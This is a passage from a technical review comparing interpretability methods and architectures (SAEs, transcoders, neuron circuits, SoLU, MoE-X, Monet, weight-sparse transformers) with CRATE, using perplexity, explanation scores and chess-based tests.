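The SAEs in this comparison follow a 2023 method, and researchers have since changed the parts that caused problems. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, trace several problems to the L1 penalty and report a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction with a gated design. JumpReLU SAEs, the kind used in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, set a feature's activation to zero if it is below a learned threshold and leave it unchanged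 if it is above. In the Korean example, a JumpReLU SAE could give the full value of 5 instead of 4.5.

Such SAEs would probably lower the spliced losses. It is less clear that they would raise the interpretation scores, because SAE type has explained little of the variation in scores elsewhere.

An SAE learns to reproduce a set of activations, while a transcoder learns to compute an MLP's output from its input through a wide, sparse hidden layer, so it describes what the MLP does as well as what it contains. CRATE's ISTA block has a quite similar role, but it is part of the model, whereas a transcoder approximates part of a model that has already been trained. Some detailed recent studies of how language models reach an answer are based on cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to the output of several later layers. Like SAEs, both kinds of transcoder are approximations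 and leave some error.

### Are the dense model's neurons good enough?

Arora and colleagues question whether these learned features are needed. Their subject-verb agreement test also compared neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B by counting how many of each are needed to account for the model's answer. The SAEs had eight times as many features as input dimensions.

The test keeps a chosen set of units, the circuit, and replaces the activation of every other unit with its average over a dataset. Let m be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. Then

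faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with nothing) ÷ (m of the full model − m with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every unit has its average value. If m is 4.5 for the full model, 0.5 with nothing and 4.1 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, replaces the circuit itself and keeps everything else. It should be close to zero, because the model shouldn't manage without the circuit.

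About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, and SAE features did no better. Two choices explain why earlier work had found neurons so much worse. Many studies had used the MLP's output, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together, and those circuits were about 100 times larger. The other choice was how to estimate each unit's contribution. With integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several intermediate activations, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. The gap closed with RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear ones that match them on the given input.

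RelP helped the SAE features only slightly or not at all, so an attribution method better suited to SAEs might put them ahead again. But the test also favored the SAEs by allowing their error terms into the circuit, even though nobody can interpret those terms. Results on two Gemma 2 models were similar, and SAE width made little difference there.

Arora and colleagues repeated a well-known city-to-capital experiment that had used cross-layer transcoders. For the question about Dallas, they found a circuit of 257 neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in the original study, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model answered with the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

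The circuit includes 234 neurons besides the 23 listed, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand.

This work weakens the argument that CRATE is preferable because SAEs have reconstruction errors. Like CRATE's neurons, those of an ordinary transformer have no reconstruction error, and using them requires no extra training and doesn't increase perplexity. The findings may not apply to GPT-2, though, because Llama uses gated MLPs, which Arora and colleagues suspect help keep neuron activity sparse, and is about 65 times the size of GPT-2-12L.

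The neuron descriptions in the Dallas study come from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which covers all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also uses a simulation score, computed on 20 top excerpts and five random ones. In a comparison with human-written descriptions, the automatic ones averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. On the scale used for CRATE and GPT-2, 0.61 would be 61, and none of those models averages as high as 15.

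The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The Llama test contains more top excerpts, and Llama is a much larger model. Choi and colleagues also put far more effort into each explanation. They trained a simulator for the task, generated 25 descriptions per neuron and kept the best. For one neuron, five sampled descriptions scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best correctly identified word fragments such as "ab" and "LAB", and the others were vague or wrong.

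If a neuron can score 1 or 86 depending on the description, low averages for CRATE and GPT-2 may partly reflect poor explanations. Choi and colleagues put the cost of describing a neuron at about $0.046. At that rate, describing every neuron in CRATE-12L and GPT-2-12L would cost about $3,400, plus the expense of adapting the simulator. This would show whether CRATE still scores higher when the neurons in both models are explained well.

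## Other architectures built for interpretable neurons

CRATE's neurons are more interpretable than those of standard transformers, but its perplexity is considerably worse. Several other designs also build sparsity into the model, and papers on some of them report larger gains in interpretability with almost no loss in prediction quality. These designs usually have other drawbacks, such as needing more parameters or far more computation, or moving information to parts of the model that the interpretability scores don't cover.

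### Softmax linear units

An early attempt at Anthropic changed only the MLP's activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

SoLU's softmax runs over all the neurons in the layer, so large values suppress small ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). CRATE's second ISTA step also makes neurons suppress one another, but mainly those with similar directions.

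SoLU weakens concepts that are spread over several neurons more than concepts that have a neuron to themselves. In a layer of eight neurons, the vectors (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) both have a length of 4. SoLU reduces the length of the first to about 3.5 and that of the second to about 0.9.

On its own, this change made the models perform only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation after SoLU. In models of up to 50 billion parameters, the loss then mostly stayed within 0.01 nats of the baseline, a difference of about 1% in perplexity.

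To measure interpretability, three of the researchers rated neurons by hand without knowing which model each came from. They spent one to two minutes per neuron reading about 20 pieces of text where it fired strongly, and called the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from each model, at five model sizes.

The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60% in the models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% at 64 layers. With 60 neurons per model, the standard error of such a difference is about 9 percentage points, so the gain at 64 layers could easily be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the two designs, so SoLU may account for only part of the improvement.

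The normalisation also creates a problem, because the raters saw the activations before this step. In the eight-neuron example, the spread-out concept is barely visible at that point, but the normalisation gives both vectors the same length again, so later layers receive the concept at full strength. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the model recovers its performance through features hidden this way. One of them sorted about a thousand pieces of text for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", and found that many more of the weak activations came from unrelated text after normalisation. This fits their suspicion, though the check was informal and not blinded.

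They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their rating method, because a neuron that looks monosemantic when it fires strongly may not be monosemantic in general. The same objection applies to CRATE's top-and-random score. Information may be hidden in CRATE in a similar way, because the next layer normalises the code's output. Many weak activations could then carry information together without much effect on the scores.

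### MoE-X: one wide, sparse MLP

A different approach is to give a layer many more neurons but compute only some of them for each token. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) does this with MoE-X, a mixture of experts. Each layer has several MLPs (the experts) and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

Let z⁽ʲ⁾ be the hidden activations of expert j, W⁽ʲ⁾ its output matrix and ωⱼ the weight it gets from the router, which is zero for experts the router doesn't pick. The layer's output is

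Σⱼ ωⱼW⁽ʲ⁾z⁽ʲ⁾ = Wz

where W places all the output matrices side by side and z joins all the weighted activations into one long vector. A layer with M experts is therefore equivalent to a single MLP with M times as many neurons, most of them inactive.

Suppose there are three experts with three neurons each, and the router gives the first expert a weight of 0.75 and the second a weight of 0.25. If their activations are (4, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), then z is (3, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0). This looks like a sparse code, except that the last three zeros come as a block because the router skipped the third expert.

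The small language model, MoE-X-S, has 12 layers with eight experts each, and the router sends each token to two of them. The reported parameter counts imply that each expert is as wide as GPT-2's MLP. Each layer then has 24,576 neurons, of which at most 6,144 can fire on any token.

Yang and colleagues make two changes to the standard design. They use ReLU in the experts, because a smooth activation function leaves nearly all of an expert's neurons active. They also replace the standard router, which learns to pick the experts that help most with prediction. Their router picks the experts estimated to have the fewest active neurons.

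Running every expert to count its active neurons would defeat the purpose of a router, so MoE-X estimates the count. It treats the weights that connect one input coordinate to an expert's neurons as draws from a normal distribution. For a given token, the neurons' values before ReLU then also follow a normal distribution, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that are easy to compute. In an expert with D neurons,

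expected number of active neurons = D × Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With 3,072 neurons, an expert with μ/σ = −1 should have about 487 active neurons and one with μ/σ = −1.5 about 205, so the router prefers the second. The router's scores had a correlation stronger than −0.95 with the true counts. Training also adjusts the experts' weights through this estimate, which pushes them towards sparser activations.

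In models trained on chess games, the two chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. With a smooth activation function, about 4,091 of these were nonzero. With ReLU, about 313 were nonzero using a standard router and 166 using the new one.

### Perplexity and detection accuracy

MoE-X predicts text better than GPT-2 but uses more parameters. The table also includes Switch, a standard mixture of experts with the same number of active parameters as MoE-X.

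| Model | Active parameters, millions | Perplexity on OpenWebText | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 | 22.83 | 44.36 |
| GPT-2 Small with a spliced SAE | 124, plus the SAE | 31.60 | 49.16 |
| Switch-S | 180 | 18.36 | 38.90 |
| MoE-X-S | 180 | 19.42 | 42.58 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 354 | 17.19 | 35.70 |
| Switch-M | 555 | 15.43 | 34.71 |
| MoE-X-M | 555 | 14.78 | 35.16 |

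On OpenWebText, MoE-X-S has 15% lower perplexity than GPT-2 Small, but it uses 45% more parameters per token. Interpolating between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium suggests that a GPT-2 with 180 million parameters, the number MoE-X-S uses per token, would have a perplexity of about 20.6. That would reduce MoE-X-S's advantage to about 6%. Counting all eight experts, MoE-X-S has roughly 520 million parameters. GPT-2 Medium has fewer parameters in total and lower perplexity, although it uses almost twice as many per token.

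Switch is a better baseline for measuring how much designing for interpretability worsens perplexity, because it differs from MoE-X mainly in the activation function and the router. MoE-X's perplexity on OpenWebText is 6% higher than Switch's in the small models and 4% lower in the medium ones, so there is no consistent penalty. Even the 6% increase is much smaller than the 26% to 42% for the small CRATE models.

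Yang and colleagues measured interpretability by detection accuracy on 1,000 randomly chosen units per model, with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and judge. They report the results only in a chart, where MoE-X-S scores about the same as the features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, and MoE-X-M scores higher.

This is a strong result for a model's own neurons, but Yang and colleagues tested only one layer per model, the eighth of 12 in the small models and the sixteenth of 24 in the medium one. They chose middle layers because interpretability had peaked at layer 6 of 8 in a chess model. We don't know how the other layers score, and the choice of layer can matter a lot, since CRATE-6L's scores range from 5.7 to 10.5 across layers. MoE-X-M's comparison with an SAE is also uneven, because the SAE was trained on the smaller GPT-2. An SAE trained on GPT-2 Medium might have scored higher.

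The perplexity of 31.60 applies only when the SAE is spliced in. Reading its features alongside the model leaves GPT-2 at 22.83.

### Chess as a ground truth

Scores based on explanations depend on how good the explainer is. Tests on chess don't need an explainer, because the moves of a game determine where every piece stands. Yang and colleagues trained eight-layer models to predict the next character in written records of chess games, then checked whether individual neurons in the sixth layer corresponded to facts about the board.

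Coverage measures how well individual neurons detect 768 facts about a chess position, one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, such as "there is a white knight on f3". A neuron with a threshold works as a yes-or-no test for such a fact. If the knight is on f3 in 50 positions, and the neuron passes its threshold in 40 positions, 30 of which have the knight on f3, then its precision is 0.75 (30/40), its recall is 0.6 (30/50) and its F1 score is 0.67. Coverage is the average, over all the facts, of the best F1 score that any neuron reaches at any threshold.

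A second measure, reconstruction, uses only neurons that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate a fact. It rebuilds whole boards from these neurons in new games and computes the F1 score of the result.

The comparison includes several designs claimed to improve interpretability. GEGLU uses a gated MLP. PEER and Monet are mixtures of very many small experts, and Monet has horizontal and vertical versions.

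| Model, by coverage | Coverage | Reconstruction | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 | 0.211 |
| Switch | 0.424 | 0.734 | 0.212 |
| GPT-2 with GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.213 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 | 0.214 |
| GPT-2 with ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 | 0.215 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.312 | 0.528 | 0.210 |
| SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 | 0.216 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.283 | 0.482 | 0.212 |
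| GEGLU | 0.255 | 0.394 | 0.209 |

The models' perplexities per character differ by less than 1%, so weaker prediction can't explain the differences in their scores. MoE-X has the highest scores, but Switch, which wasn't designed for interpretability, has nearly the same coverage. MoE-X's own changes mostly affect reconstruction. Adding ReLU to the experts of a standard mixture raises reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829, and the new router adds only another 0.011.

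In an ordinary MLP, ReLU lowers both scores. This matters for CRATE because its comparison lacks a baseline known to use ReLU. The chess results suggest that such a baseline wouldn't necessarily score higher than a GPT-2 with GELU. However, in a preliminary study with several model sizes, Yang and colleagues found that sparser activations usually improved coverage, so ReLU's effect may depend on model size.

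Yang and colleagues also gave MoE-X an advantage by initialising it with the weights of a trained dense model, a technique known as upcycling. When they trained the dense model for longer as well, its coverage rose to 0.377 and its reconstruction to 0.674. A MoE-X trained from scratch reached 0.398 and 0.657, so without upcycling it is only slightly better than the dense model on coverage and slightly worse on reconstruction. They argue that training from scratch is unfair to a mixture of experts, since each expert processes only a quarter of the tokens when the router picks two out of eight.

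Coverage favours wide layers, because it scores each fact by its best neuron. The MoE-X layer has 16,384 neurons and the dense layer has 4,096. The MoE-X layer could achieve perfect coverage with 768 perfect neurons even if its other 15,616 meant nothing. Bai and Ma's averages include every scored neuron in a layer, so a model could do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other. The chess facts also leave out many concepts that a good player uses, such as an exposed king, and neurons for these would not count towards coverage.

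Increasing width may be the simplest way to raise coverage. In the preliminary study, a dense model with an MLP four times the usual width reached 0.53, and an SAE on the standard model reached 0.45. Both are higher than MoE-X's 0.428, though the scores come from separate experiments and may not be fully comparable. CRATE has only as many neurons as GPT-2, so its dictionary could be too narrow to show what sparse coding can do, and an obvious experiment is to widen it.

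### Monet's many experts

Monet's low chess scores contrast with what its designers report. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, give each layer 262,144 experts, in the hope that each one will specialise in a single concept. Storing that many separate experts would take too much memory, so Monet assembles them from parts. In the horizontal version, there are 512 input halves and 512 output halves, and every pairing counts as an expert:

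Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + b¹ᵢ) + b²ⱼ

The router scores the two halves separately and multiplies the results. If input half 32 gets a score of 0.5 and output half 49 gets 0.8, expert (32, 49) has a weight of 0.4. The vertical version splits each expert into left and right halves.

Monet seems to perform only slightly worse than standard transformers. Park and colleagues compare it with LLaMA-style transformers of similar size, all trained on 100 billion tokens, using the average score on eight question-answering tests. The vertical version of Monet scores 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points lower without examples in the prompt, and 0.7 to 1.7 points lower with five. At the largest size, it scores 51.1% without examples, and the LLaMA-style model scores 52.0%. By comparison, inserting SAEs at the MLP outputs of Gemma 2 2B lowers its average from 57.1% to 47.3%. These are test scores rather than perplexities,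 so they can't be compared directly with CRATE's losses.

The evidence that Monet's experts are monosemantic is weaker. Park and colleagues show hand-picked experts with the tokens that activate them most. They label one expert "Chemical Compounds". Its top tokens include parts of "HClO" and "SO2", but others come from "Formula F1 and Formula F2", which seem to be names of products under comparison. The expert may respond to letters in anything that looks like a formula, in which case the label is too narrow.

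Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet does badly on chess because its routing method ties the experts' scores together, so the experts can't work independently. In the example above, the weights of experts (32, 49) and (32, 50) both depend on the 0.5 for input half 32. The chess test may also be unfair to Monet, because it scores hidden activations weighted by the router, whereas Park and colleagues' claim is about which experts the router picks. A chess test that used the routing scores of whole experts would be closer to that claim.

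### Sparse weights

The designs described so far limit how many neurons are active, while *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) limits how many connections each neuron has. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. A neuron with few connections has less opportunity to take part in unrelated computations.

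They trained these models on Python code and judged them by how small a part of the network could perform each of 20 simple tasks they wrote, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that still reached a target loss when every other unit was fixed at its average value. They then counted the connections between the units in each circuit and averaged the counts over the tasks. At a similar pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense one.

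The quotation mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where the model uses it to predict the matching closing mark.

Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a mistake. They found that one model measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Interpretation scores can't provide this kind of evidence because they cover only when a neuron fires.

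Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics cards are inefficient at multiplying matrices with scattered zeros. CRATE-12L needs only about 1.5 times as much computation per token as its GPT-2 counterpart. If the total number of weights in a sparse model stays fixed, making more of them zero raises the loss and shrinks the circuits. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant lowers the loss and shrinks the circuits. However, Gao and colleagues haven't scaled past tens of millions of nonzero weights while preserving interpretability.

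They also added a dense table that predicts the next token from only the current one, so that the sparse part of the network doesn't have to memorise common pairs of tokens. CRATE uses its neurons for these simple predictions too. Giving it a similar table might lower its loss and free some neurons to represent other concepts, without adding anything hard to interpret.

A circuit can be small even if some of its neurons aren't monosemantic. Gao and colleagues checked the units of the quotation mark circuit on the full training distribution and found that some, but not all, responded to a single thing. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also had other functions.

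Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single weights. They set a weight to zero, collected the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied, and separately only where it didn't.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.04. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 3.01, which recovers 75% of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else instead lowers the loss to 3.03, which recovers 25%. This rule would just pass, because the test requires at least 75% recovery where the rule applies and at most 25% elsewhere. The rule also can't apply to more than half of all tokens.

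| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to write the rule | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages leave out weights that are exactly zero. The two models trained on simple stories are the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture. The sparse one has 1.6 times as many explainable weights on the original text and more than six times as many on new text. Checking explanations on new text can evidently change the size of a gap, which is another reason to repeat Bai and Ma's scoring on fresh samples. But part of the gap may come from counting individual weights. A dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so each one has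 a smaller effect that is harder to describe.

### Neuron scores at equal loss

None of these studies compares the neurons of sparse and dense language models at the same width or at the same loss, but *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does both. It uses a TopK rule, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. It scores interpretability by how accurately a language model classifies texts using an explanation of a neuron, averaged over 100 neurons. Guessing would score 0.5.

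| Model | Width setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 32 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same width | 32 | 0.667 |
| Dense, same validation loss | 4 | 0.605 |
| Dense, smallest | 1 | 0.565 |

Increasing the width of the dense model from 4 to 32 adds 0.06 to the score, and making the wide model sparse adds another 0.20, so sparsity has a much larger effect than width here. The sparse model also scores higher than a dense model with the same loss, so weaker prediction does not explain the difference. However, the sparse model has to be eight times as wide as the dense one to predict equally well.

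The CRATE study lacks these comparisons. They show that sparse activations can make neurons much easier to explain without raising the loss, but they don't show that CRATE's version of sparsity has the same effect. TopK keeps only a small number of neurons active, whereas about a third of the neurons in CRATE-6L are active on an average token.

Mixtures of experts built only for performance may already have some of this benefit. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to recognise concepts from a limited number of neurons. In mixtures of experts, probes using a single neuron often did nearly as well as probes using more, while in dense OLMo models, single-neuron probes did much worse. This agrees with Switch's high coverage in the chess test. But each probe used the best neuron for its concept, so the result is weak evidence about the average neuron.

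### Which results can be compared

The table gives each design's main result against its own dense baseline, unless it says otherwise.

| Design | Measure | Dense baseline | New design | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE, 12 layers | Top-and-random score | 6.34 | 6.8 | Higher perplexity (26% to 42% in the small models) |
| SoLU, 1 to 40 layers | Neurons that people rated interpretable | about 35% | about 60% | About 1% in perplexity at most; possibly hidden features |
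| MoE-X-S, language | Detection accuracy, one layer | SAE features on GPT-2 | About equal to the SAE | 15% lower perplexity, 45% more active parameters |
| MoE-X, chess | Coverage | 0.356 | 0.428 | About equal loss, four times as many neurons |
| Monet, vertical, chess | Coverage | 0.356 | 0.283 | About equal loss |
| SoLU, chess | Coverage | 0.356 | 0.306 | About equal loss |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Connections per circuit | about 16 times as many | – | Similar loss, 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
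| Sparse Transformer | Classification accuracy | 0.605 | 0.866 | Equal loss, eight times the width |

Only the three chess rows can be compared directly, because they share the same data, measure and baseline. The scores for MoE-X-S and Sparse Transformer both come from asking a language model to classify texts, but the models, texts and judges differ, so a difference of a few points would mean little. SoLU's result depends heavily on the measure. It did much better than the baseline with human raters but worse on chess, possibly because the raters judged typical neurons by their strongest activations, while coverage uses the best neuron for each fact.

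CRATE can't be ranked against the other designs, because nobody seems to have measured its detection accuracy or trained it on chess. Measuring detection accuracy would require no new training if the existing CRATE models are available. The chess test would require training a new model, but a small one, since Yang and colleagues ran their chess experiments on four A40 graphics cards. That test would show whether CRATE's neurons correspond to known facts about the board, without relying on an explainer or a simulator.
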